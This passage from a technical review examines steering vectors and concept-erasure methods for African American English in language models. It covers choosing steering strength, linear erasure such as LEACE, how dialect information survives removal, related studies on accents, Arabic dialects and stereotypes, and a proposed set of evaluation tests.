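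Comprehension of AAE is also untested. On 500 general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and 200 maths problems (GSM8K), steering changed accuracy by −1.5 to +2.5 points, which is within sampling error. These results make a large loss of general ability unlikely, but both benchmarks are in standard English. They are also too small to reliably detect a 3-point change, the size of the gap Yang found between AAE and standard English. Running ReDial with and without steering would test AAE comprehension directly.

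### Choosing the strength

The researchers chose β separately for each model on 1,000 validation pairs. The results for Phi-4 show why they didn't simply use the strongest setting:

| Phi-4 | β = 0 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE-matched choices (%) | 38.2 | 49.3 | 58.8 | 70.4 |
| Standard-matched choices (%) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 68.1 |
| Perplexity of AAE text | 121.9 | 110.2 | 111.4 | 140.3 |
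| Perplexity of standard text | 26.5 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 45.2 |

At β = 1, Phi-4 chose AAE most often but predicted AAE text worse than it did without steering. The rate of matching choices therefore can't measure how well a model handles AAE. The researchers selected β = 0.6 for both Phi models, 0.8 for Gemma and Mistral, and 1 for DeepSeek and Llama. Because 1 was the highest value tested, a higher one might have worked better for DeepSeek and Llama.

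A fixed strength may be too weak for some texts and too strong for others. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the strength for each token, adding as much of the direction as possible while keeping the hidden state within the range of normal examples of the target behaviour. Across six models and seven datasets, this method had an average rank of 1.67 out of four, while two fixed strengths averaged 2.52 and 3.07.

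For dialect, this would also require deciding when to steer. If AAE were always the target, the method would push standard English text towards AAE as far as the limit allowed. A probe could first identify the user's dialect and switch steering on only for AAE.

### Why some directions fail

A direction that works on average can still fail on individual texts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between training pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of hidden states were well separated along the average difference. For AAE, steering could push the model the wrong way on many texts despite an average gain of about 20 points. Reporting the change in b_A for each text would reveal these failures.

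Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, turned separation into a simple ratio of signal to noise:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V_AAE + V_standard)

For dialect, μ is the average difference between AAE and standard hidden states, and each V is the total variance within one variety. If μ is 10 units long and each V is 200, the SNR is 100 / 400 = 0.25. Across six models and 38 datasets, none about dialect, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly a direction changed multiple-choice answers. Computing it before steering would be a low-compute way to discard weak directions.

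A high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) would not establish that the direction encodes dialect. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that SNR closely tracked how well the average difference recovered a known direction in an artificial test, but the other properties in that test varied at random. The authorship difference in REAL-AAE is consistent, so it would also raise the SNR.

Steering a model successfully with one dialect direction doesn't show that it is the only direction that would work. Braun trained directions for the same behaviour with seven types of prompt, and the directions differed noticeably but worked about equally well. Several African American English directions could therefore have similar effects on continuations but different effects on stereotypes, which would let researchers choose among them.

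### Do users want AAE from a model?

Matching the user's dialect makes sense when a model continues the user's own text, but is more questionable when the model replies as itself. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools for *Should AI Mimic People?*. Participants described corrections of their African American English as hurtful and alienating, but were also uncomfortable when tools imitated it, because the imitation relied on assumptions about them.

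In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations. Respondents mostly wanted either standard English or the option to choose. They leaned towards standard English for email and were more open to automatic detection of their dialect in text messages. A setting that users control would fit these answers better than steering every AAE prompt.

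AAE fared less well when people actually used an assistant. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had 498 Black Americans familiar with AAE answer hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using AAE and the other standard English. Participants who recognised the AAE trusted the standard English assistant more, found it less frustrating and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. The effects on trust and reliance were small (0.19 and 0.12 standard deviations), but the preference for the standard English assistant was larger (0.44).

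GPT-4 had written the AAE suggestions, and one participant said that the assistant "sounds like a joke and not natural". More natural AAE might therefore have done better, but it wouldn't change the view of other participants, who felt that an AI should use standard English.

The quality of generated AAE also varies between models. In a separate task, Sandoval and colleagues asked 228 Black Americans to rate continuations by people and by three models on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, the raters did not find most of the generated AAE mocking or offensive. But they gave GPT-4o mini's interview continuations 1.18 for containing AAE markers, compared with 0.18 for the real speakers. They gave Llama 3's tweet continuations 0.14 for mocking AAE, compared with −0.79 for the originals. If a model already exaggerates AAE, a direction that only adds more markers would exaggerate it further, so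 the low rate of exaggeration in the steering experiment needs to be checked in each new model.

### Reversing the direction

The same direction could be used against AAE speakers. A negative β would push hidden states towards standard English, so a company could standardise users' writing without retraining the model or adding a visible instruction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested only positive strengths, and steering may not work equally well in reverse, which is what Van Koevering and Field found with hedged language. The paper also warns against using the method to imitate a dialect without its speakers' consent.

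Subtracting the same dialect vector from every hidden state leaves the dialect information in place. It shifts AAE and standard texts by the same amount, so the distance between them at that layer stays the same. A probe could still separate them just as well after its constant term is adjusted, and later layers could still use the difference. Removing the information requires an operation that depends on the hidden state, such as subtracting each state's own component along the dialect direction.

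## Removing a dialect representation without harming comprehension

Subtracting each hidden state's own component along the dialect direction is a projection:

h_new = h − (h · u) u

Here u is the dialect direction scaled to length 1. Suppose hidden states have only three numbers and u is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an AAE sentence has the hidden state (4, 7, 2), its component along u is 8, and subtracting 8u leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 2). If the standard version has the hidden state (1, 3, 2), its component is 3, and subtracting 3u also leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 2), so a probe can no longer distinguish the two sentences.

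The example works perfectly only because the two states differ in a single direction, u. Real pairs of states differ in many directions, so researchers have to decide which and how many to remove.

### Repeated projection and closed-form erasure

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Researchers train a linear classifier to detect a property, project its weight direction out of the hidden states, train another classifier on the result, and repeat. One round is usually not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every round also shortens the hidden states, and enough rounds would shrink them to zero.

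A single projection can do about as well if it targets the right direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed the difference between two groups' average vectors, which made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did and changed the rest of the space less. For dialect, the difference between the averages is the dialect direction. Removing it gives both varieties the same average hidden state, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the hidden state. However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score may still rank one group above the other more often than chance.

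Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also makes the averages equal, but it changes the hidden states as little as possible on average. Its formula is

h_new = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P then projects onto the direction that separates the varieties, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. With two varieties, the formula reduces to h minus a multiple of the dialect direction. Unlike ordinary projection, LEACE calculates that multiple by giving little weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons.

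In the example above, the gap between the varieties was (3, 4, 0). Suppose the three numbers vary independently within each variety, and the first has nine times the variance of the second. If a change of topic raises the first number by 5, part of that rise lies along the gap, so ordinary projection subtracts an extra (1.8, 2.4, 0). LEACE subtracts only about (0.3, 0.4, 0), so it preserves more of the topic information.

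*LEACE* (2023) also derives a version for texts whose label is known. With equal numbers of AAE and standard English texts, it moves every state half the gap towards the other variety. All AAE states shift by the same amount in the same direction, so the difference between "he be working" and "he working" stays intact at that layer. But this version needs a reliable dialect label for every text, and many writers mix varieties.

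### How dialect information survives erasure

An eraser fitted on one set of texts may fail on another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used 7,500 maths problems in eleven languages to find the ten directions that separate the languages' average hidden states. They projected these directions out of the hidden states for 250 other problems, then tested linear probes trained on unedited states and others trained on edited states.

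| Model | Old probe, language directions removed (%) | Old probe, high-variance directions removed (%) | New probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100 |

The old probe alone would have suggested that the removal had largely worked in three models, but a new probe could still identify the language perfectly, where guessing would score about 9%. The old probe also failed after the researchers removed high-variance directions found without language labels, although it still scored 100% after they removed random directions. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the language directions were the right ones.

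In theory, removing ten directions is enough to make eleven averages equal, so a new linear probe should have failed on the original problems. It probably succeeded on the second set because that set contained professional translations of school-level problems, while the original contained machine translations of competition problems. Small gaps between the averages would have remained in the second set, and a probe can work with a small gap if it is consistent. An eraser fitted on AAE tweets could fail on job applications for the same reason.

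Information can also survive in a form that linear probes can't detect. Suppose that after erasure, one number is always close to 0 for standard texts, while for AAE texts it is +5 or −5 equally often. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier can't separate the varieties, but squaring the number separates them perfectly. The model's feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so they might be able to use the difference. *Shielded Representations* removes some information of this kind by using a neural network as the classifier, but it can only target what that network detects.

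Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier edit removed. If a researcher edits only the last token, attention in the next layer can bring dialect information back from the other tokens. Editing every token at one layer prevents this, but the hidden states still encode which words are present, so a later layer could rebuild the dialect information from an AAE word such as "finna". Erasing at every layer would make this harder, but would risk more damage to comprehension.

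*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) offers a similar explanation for why ablation barely reduced stereotypes in two small models. In GPT-2 Small, D'Souza ranked individual units by how much more they activated on stereotyped sentence endings than on other endings. Switching off the top 300 one at a time had an average effect of 0.03% or less on the likelihood of the stereotype. The largest reduction in the results table was 0.71%, and between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely. The ranking method may partly explain these results. It used ratios of activations, some above 700,000, and a ratio that large usually means that the unit barely activated on the other sentence, so it doesn't show that the unit matters.

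Removing a better-chosen set of units had little more effect on model behavior. Removing about 5% of the units in the attention heads reduced a stereotype probe to chance accuracy. But when D'Souza switched off the most important units while the models ran, the share of stereotyped sentences that Llama 3.2 1B preferred fell only from 58.22% to 57.68%, where 50% would be neutral. In GPT-2, a probe on the word embeddings alone was already 73% accurate, so later layers could recover the signal from the words. Dialect is likely to be at least as persistent, because spelling and vocabulary reveal it clearly.

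### Dialect forms carry meaning

Even perfect erasure could harm comprehension, because the forms that reveal a dialect also carry meaning. A model that can't use habitual "be", which marks repeated action, may read "he be working" as an error for "he is working" or "he'll be working". A model also needs the form when it quotes, edits or continues someone's writing.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented example to show why an edit shouldn't aim to remove everything that predicts a property. Suppose "go" occurs only in the singular ("goes") and "walk" only in the plural, and the model represents grammatical number along one axis and the choice of verb along another. Removing the number axis is the right edit, even though the choice of verb still predicts number perfectly. Removing every clue to number would mean deleting both axes, and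 with them the difference between going and walking. Similarly, "finna" means roughly "about to" in African American English and seldom occurs in standard English, so an eraser that removed every clue to the dialect would also have to remove this word's meaning.

Guerner and colleagues therefore go beyond erasure and require that the removed subspace contain all the information about the property and nothing else, and that the remaining space keep everything unrelated to it. For grammatical number in English verbs, LEACE found a single direction that came fairly close to meeting these requirements. Changing it controlled which verb form a model generated, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French. Some grammatical properties are evidently easier to isolate than others, and a dialect combines many such properties.

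Whether erasing a dialect direction removes meaning depends partly on the text pairs used to compute it. "He be working" describes a habit. If it is paired with "he usually works", the habitual meaning cancels in the subtraction. If it is paired with "he is working", the direction includes the difference between a habit and a current activity, so projecting it out removes part of a distinction needed for comprehension.

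The effect of erasing the dialect also depends on the layer. Erasing it in an early layer may remove the cue the model needs to represent the sentence as describing a habit. That meaning may survive an edit in a later layer, but by then the model may already have linked the dialect to a stereotype. If the model represents the habitual meaning before it makes that link, the best layer for the edit would be between the two steps.

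### Accents in speech recognition

In speech recognition, treating dialects unequally means comprehending some of them less well. *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) studied Wav2Vec2-base, a speech transcription model, using 100 recordings in each of seven English accents. A probe on eight dimensions of layer 3 identified the accent with 96.3% accuracy. Parekh then halved each hidden state's component in those dimensions and measured the share of words the model got wrong.

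| Accent | Word error rate before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| African | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| Bermuda | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Singapore | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| Wales | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Malaysia | 39.8 | 40.4 |
| Indian | 40.7 | 41.0 |

The average error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best and worst accents widened from 21.3 to 21.7 points. Parekh concludes that the same directions help distinguish accents and speech sounds, so weakening them makes the sounds harder to tell apart. That is plausible, but changes this small could be noise, and Parekh did not report the effect of weakening random dimensions by the same amount. Halving a component also removes none of its information, because a later layer could double it. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that the model makes more errors for some speakers because it encodes their accents.

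### Separating Arabic dialects from the standard

When a model writes in a dialect, the representation that causes trouble may be that of the standard variety. Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to rewrite sentences from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) into the dialects of 25 cities, and back again. As training went on, they repeatedly fitted a probe to distinguish MSA from the dialects and used its weights to define an MSA subspace. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

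L = L_LM + 0.01 × (average length of the hidden states' components in the MSA subspace)

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text. The penalty discourages the model from using the MSA subspace but doesn't delete it. The table gives chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a reference translation, based mainly on short sequences of characters.

| Output | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
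|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 16.92 | 21.81 |
| Doha | 21.82 | 25.57 |
| Beirut | 18.49 | 20.24 |
| Rabat | 19.91 | 20.26 |
| Tunis | 17.94 | 17.78 |
| Reverse direction | 18.43 | 15.75 |

Cairo and Doha improved considerably, while Rabat and Tunis barely changed. Elshabrawy and colleagues describe the loss in the reverse direction as worse Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but their chart labels it as English. They report an average gain of 2.0 points across 25 dialects, but the averages in the chart (19.02 and 21.13) exactly match those of the five cities shown, so it is unclear whether the gain holds for the other 20. Penalizing a random subspace would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to MSA.

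Completely separating a dialect from the standard variety might not be desirable. Elshabrawy and colleagues found that, in the models they examined before fine-tuning, Arabic dialects tended to score better when their hidden states pointed in directions closer to those for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), especially in the early and middle layers. They suggest that dialects benefit from what a model has learned from MSA. This is a reason to expect that some overlap with standard English helps with African American English (AAE).

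### Blocking one judgement

Most uses don't require removing dialect everywhere in a model. An employer, for example, might want to block only the path from dialect to the model's ratings of applicants, so that writing in AAE doesn't affect the ratings but the model still understands what applicants wrote.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes global erasure from conditional erasure, which works separately within each category of the task. Suppose the AAE texts in a sample contain more complaints than the standard ones. Global erasure would treat part of the difference between complaints and praise as dialect and remove it. Conditional erasure would compare complaints only with complaints. Well-matched pairs have much the same effect, since both versions of a text make the same complaint.

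Another eraser, SPLINCE, removes the unwanted property while preserving the linear relationship between hidden states and a chosen label. For AAE, the label could mark whether a sentence describes a habit. This would protect only labeled meanings, so it might preserve the model's understanding of habitual "be" but still damage its understanding of completive "done".

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether demographic stereotypes could be removed from Gemma 2 9B without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. In one task, the model matched 400 names to a race or gender. In another, it assigned a race or gender to 41 professions, where an unbiased model would spread its answers evenly. The researchers switched off 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer, chosen either by their estimated effect on the output or by their correlation with a group.

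| Features switched off | Change in profession bias | Change in name recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Race, chosen by effect | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, chosen by correlation | Slight reduction | −14.5% |
| Gender, chosen by effect | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Education, chosen by effect | +75.5% | – |
| Education, chosen by correlation | −30.7% | – |

The education rows compare the qualifications the model assigned to each profession with US labour statistics. After the harmful edit, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. Choosing features by their effect worked best for race and gender but worst for education, so a method that works for one bias may worsen another.

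The race result is the best evidence here that a model's stereotypes about a group can be partly separated from its ability to recognize that group. Shan and Mueller call the two mechanisms independent, but they also describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition. Partial separation fits their numbers better. A model that answered at random would also look unbiased on the profession task, but name recognition fell only slightly, which suggests that the edit did more than add noise. Bias still increased for some jobs, including janitor and carpenter.

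Many of the features that Shan and Mueller switched off responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than to mentions of a group. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates it with particular groups. If that is right, some of the bias against AAE speakers could come from how the model treats informal writing. Removing a dialect direction would then miss part of the cause, unless that direction also represented informality.

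Recognising a name is much simpler than understanding a sentence, so the study doesn't show that the same edit would spare comprehension of AAE.

### Replacing a property instead of deleting it

Deleting a property may also be the wrong kind of edit. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared ways of changing whether BERT, an older language model, represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. The paper scored each method from 0 to 1 on completeness (how fully the method changed the subject's grammatical number) and selectivity (how little it changed the number of another noun).

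INLP, which deletes the property from hidden states, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves each state to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion does badly because it creates hidden states unlike any that a real sentence would produce. For example, every English subject is singular or plural, so "boy" can be changed to "boys" but not to a form without number.

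Every English sentence is in some dialect. Setting an AAE sentence's component along the dialect direction to the average for standard English may therefore disturb the model less than setting it to zero. But this also makes standard English the default, so the model might rewrite users' AAE, which is the opposite of the goal of the AAE steering experiments.

### Gains that hide a cost

An edit can improve one score by changing what the model does. Punglia and colleagues also edited Qwen2.5 7B while it processed maths problems in eleven languages, weakening the language component in the middle layers and strengthening it near the output. They counted how many answers were correct, how many were in the question's language, and how many were both.

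| Edit | Correct (%) | Right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, lower strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, normal strength | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The edit with the highest accuracy seems to have worked partly by making the model switch languages. Punglia and colleagues got a similar gain without any edit by replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English ones, and the model again stopped answering in the user's language. Only three of the 37 edits they tried increased the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language. They picked the best one using the same problems they used to report its score, so its 1.6-point gain needs confirmation on new problems.

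The equivalent failure for AAE would be a model that scores better because it converts the user's text to standard English. When users want to keep their dialect, an answer should count as a success only if it is correct and preserves that dialect.

### When a model represents race less

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a case where a model that represented a social group less clearly treated it less fairly, the opposite of what removal assumes. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its aligned version, which had extra training meant to make it helpful and harmless.

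| Test | Base (%) | Aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with statements linking "black" to bad traits, guilt or weapons | 49.6 | 8.1 |
| Pairs "black" with such words when asked to match words | 64.1 | 91.4 |

An unbiased model would score about 50% on the matching task. To find out why alignment had increased the bias, Sun and colleagues copied the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the matching prompts into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. In the aligned version of the smaller Llama 3 8B, the copied states pushed the answer towards colour, while in the base version they pushed it slightly towards race. They propose that the aligned model's safety training takes effect only when the model represents race.

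The researchers then made the 8B model represent race more strongly. Replacing the hidden states for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the early layers on examples that treat the words as racial terms reduced biased pairings to 42.3% and agreement with stereotyped statements from 61.1% to 11.5%. However, the share of responses that failed to give an answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%, and to 16.8% when the researchers fine-tuned all layers.

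The matching task relies on "black" meaning either a colour or a race, and AAE has no such ambiguity. A model that takes "black" as a colour may pair it with "guilty" because of the colour's associations, and Sun and colleagues count this as bias because a reader could interpret it racially. Their results show that removing a representation of race can also remove a safeguard that depends on it. But AAE may not trigger this safeguard, since the covert stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues measured persisted after training on human feedback. If so, erasing a model's representation of AAE would remove less protection.

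Making the model connect AAE with race might even reduce those stereotypes. But it would also make the model more likely to guess users' race from their writing, and some of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed objected to tools that made assumptions about them.

### Training for dialect robustness

If the harm comes from poor processing, researchers can train the model to handle more variation and leave its dialect representation in place. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) continued training Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text. In some versions they altered the text, for example by inserting, deleting or swapping characters. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's hidden states using only standard text, and tested the classifiers on dialects.

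Performance improved over the original model in 43 of 45 comparisons, which covered nine tasks and five kinds of training text. The average gain was 3.0 points on dialects and 0.79 points on standard varieties. Training text with character noise gave the best results on six of the nine tasks. On the task of identifying what a user wanted, it raised accuracy on German dialects from 61.1% to 71.2%. The same text without noise raised it to 65.4%, so part of the gain came from training on more German.

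With character noise, tasks improved most where the hidden states for dialect and standard text had become more similar (a correlation of 0.81). Yang found that similarity between AAE and standard texts did not predict accuracy, but that comparison used models that had not been trained to change the similarity. Greater similarity may help when it comes from learning that two spellings mean the same thing, knowledge that a model does not gain when projection forces its hidden states together.

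Random spelling changes may help a model understand "buildin'", but they can't teach it what habitual "be" means. The German dialects in these tests differ from the standard largely in spelling, while AAE also differs in grammar, so a model would probably need natural text by AAE speakers as well. Better comprehension would not be enough to remove stereotypes, since Hofmann and colleagues found stronger ones in the models that predicted AAE better. A developer might therefore need to train the model on AAE and separately weaken the link between AAE and judgements of its speakers.

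### A test for successful removal

None of these studies ran all the tests needed to judge a dialect eraser. For AAE, five would cover the main ways in which an edit can fail:

| Test | Measurement | Successful result |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect comprehension | Accuracy on the AAE prompts in ReDial, plus questions that depend on one marker | No meaningful loss overall or on any marker |
| Standard English | Accuracy on the standard versions of the same prompts | No meaningful loss |
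| Targeted disparity | Matched guise probing with new texts | The gap shrinks because judgements of AAE speakers improve |
| Control directions | The same tests after removing other directions | A much smaller effect on the gap |
| Fresh probe | New linear and nonlinear probes at the edited layer and later ones | Close to guessing if the aim is to remove dialect everywhere |

A benchmark average can hide the loss of a rare construction, so questions about single markers matter. The model could read "He be working" and answer whether he must be at work right now, or read "Ain't nobody called" and answer whether anyone called. AAE speakers should write and check these questions, including some in which "be" has its ordinary meaning.

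Each control should remove as many directions as the dialect edit does and change the hidden states by about the same amount. The results of Punglia and colleagues show that random directions alone are too weak a control, so researchers should also test high-variance directions found without dialect labels, alongside the controls for typos and informality.

If the aim is only to block one judgement, the intervention succeeds when dialect no longer affects that judgement. A probe trained after the intervention should still detect African American English, because the model needs the dialect for other purposes. For removal everywhere, a realistic target is that a new linear probe does no better than guessing. A nonlinear probe may well still succeed as long as the model can repeat the user's own words.

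Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss of comprehension they would accept, and check that the test can detect it. ReDial has 1,216 AAE prompts. If an edit switches the model's answers between right and wrong on 10% of them, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about ±1.8 percentage points. This is enough to detect a loss of 3 points, but not to rule out a loss of 1. Researchers should also choose the layer, directions and strength of the edit on one set of texts and report results on another, preferably by different writers and in a different genre.
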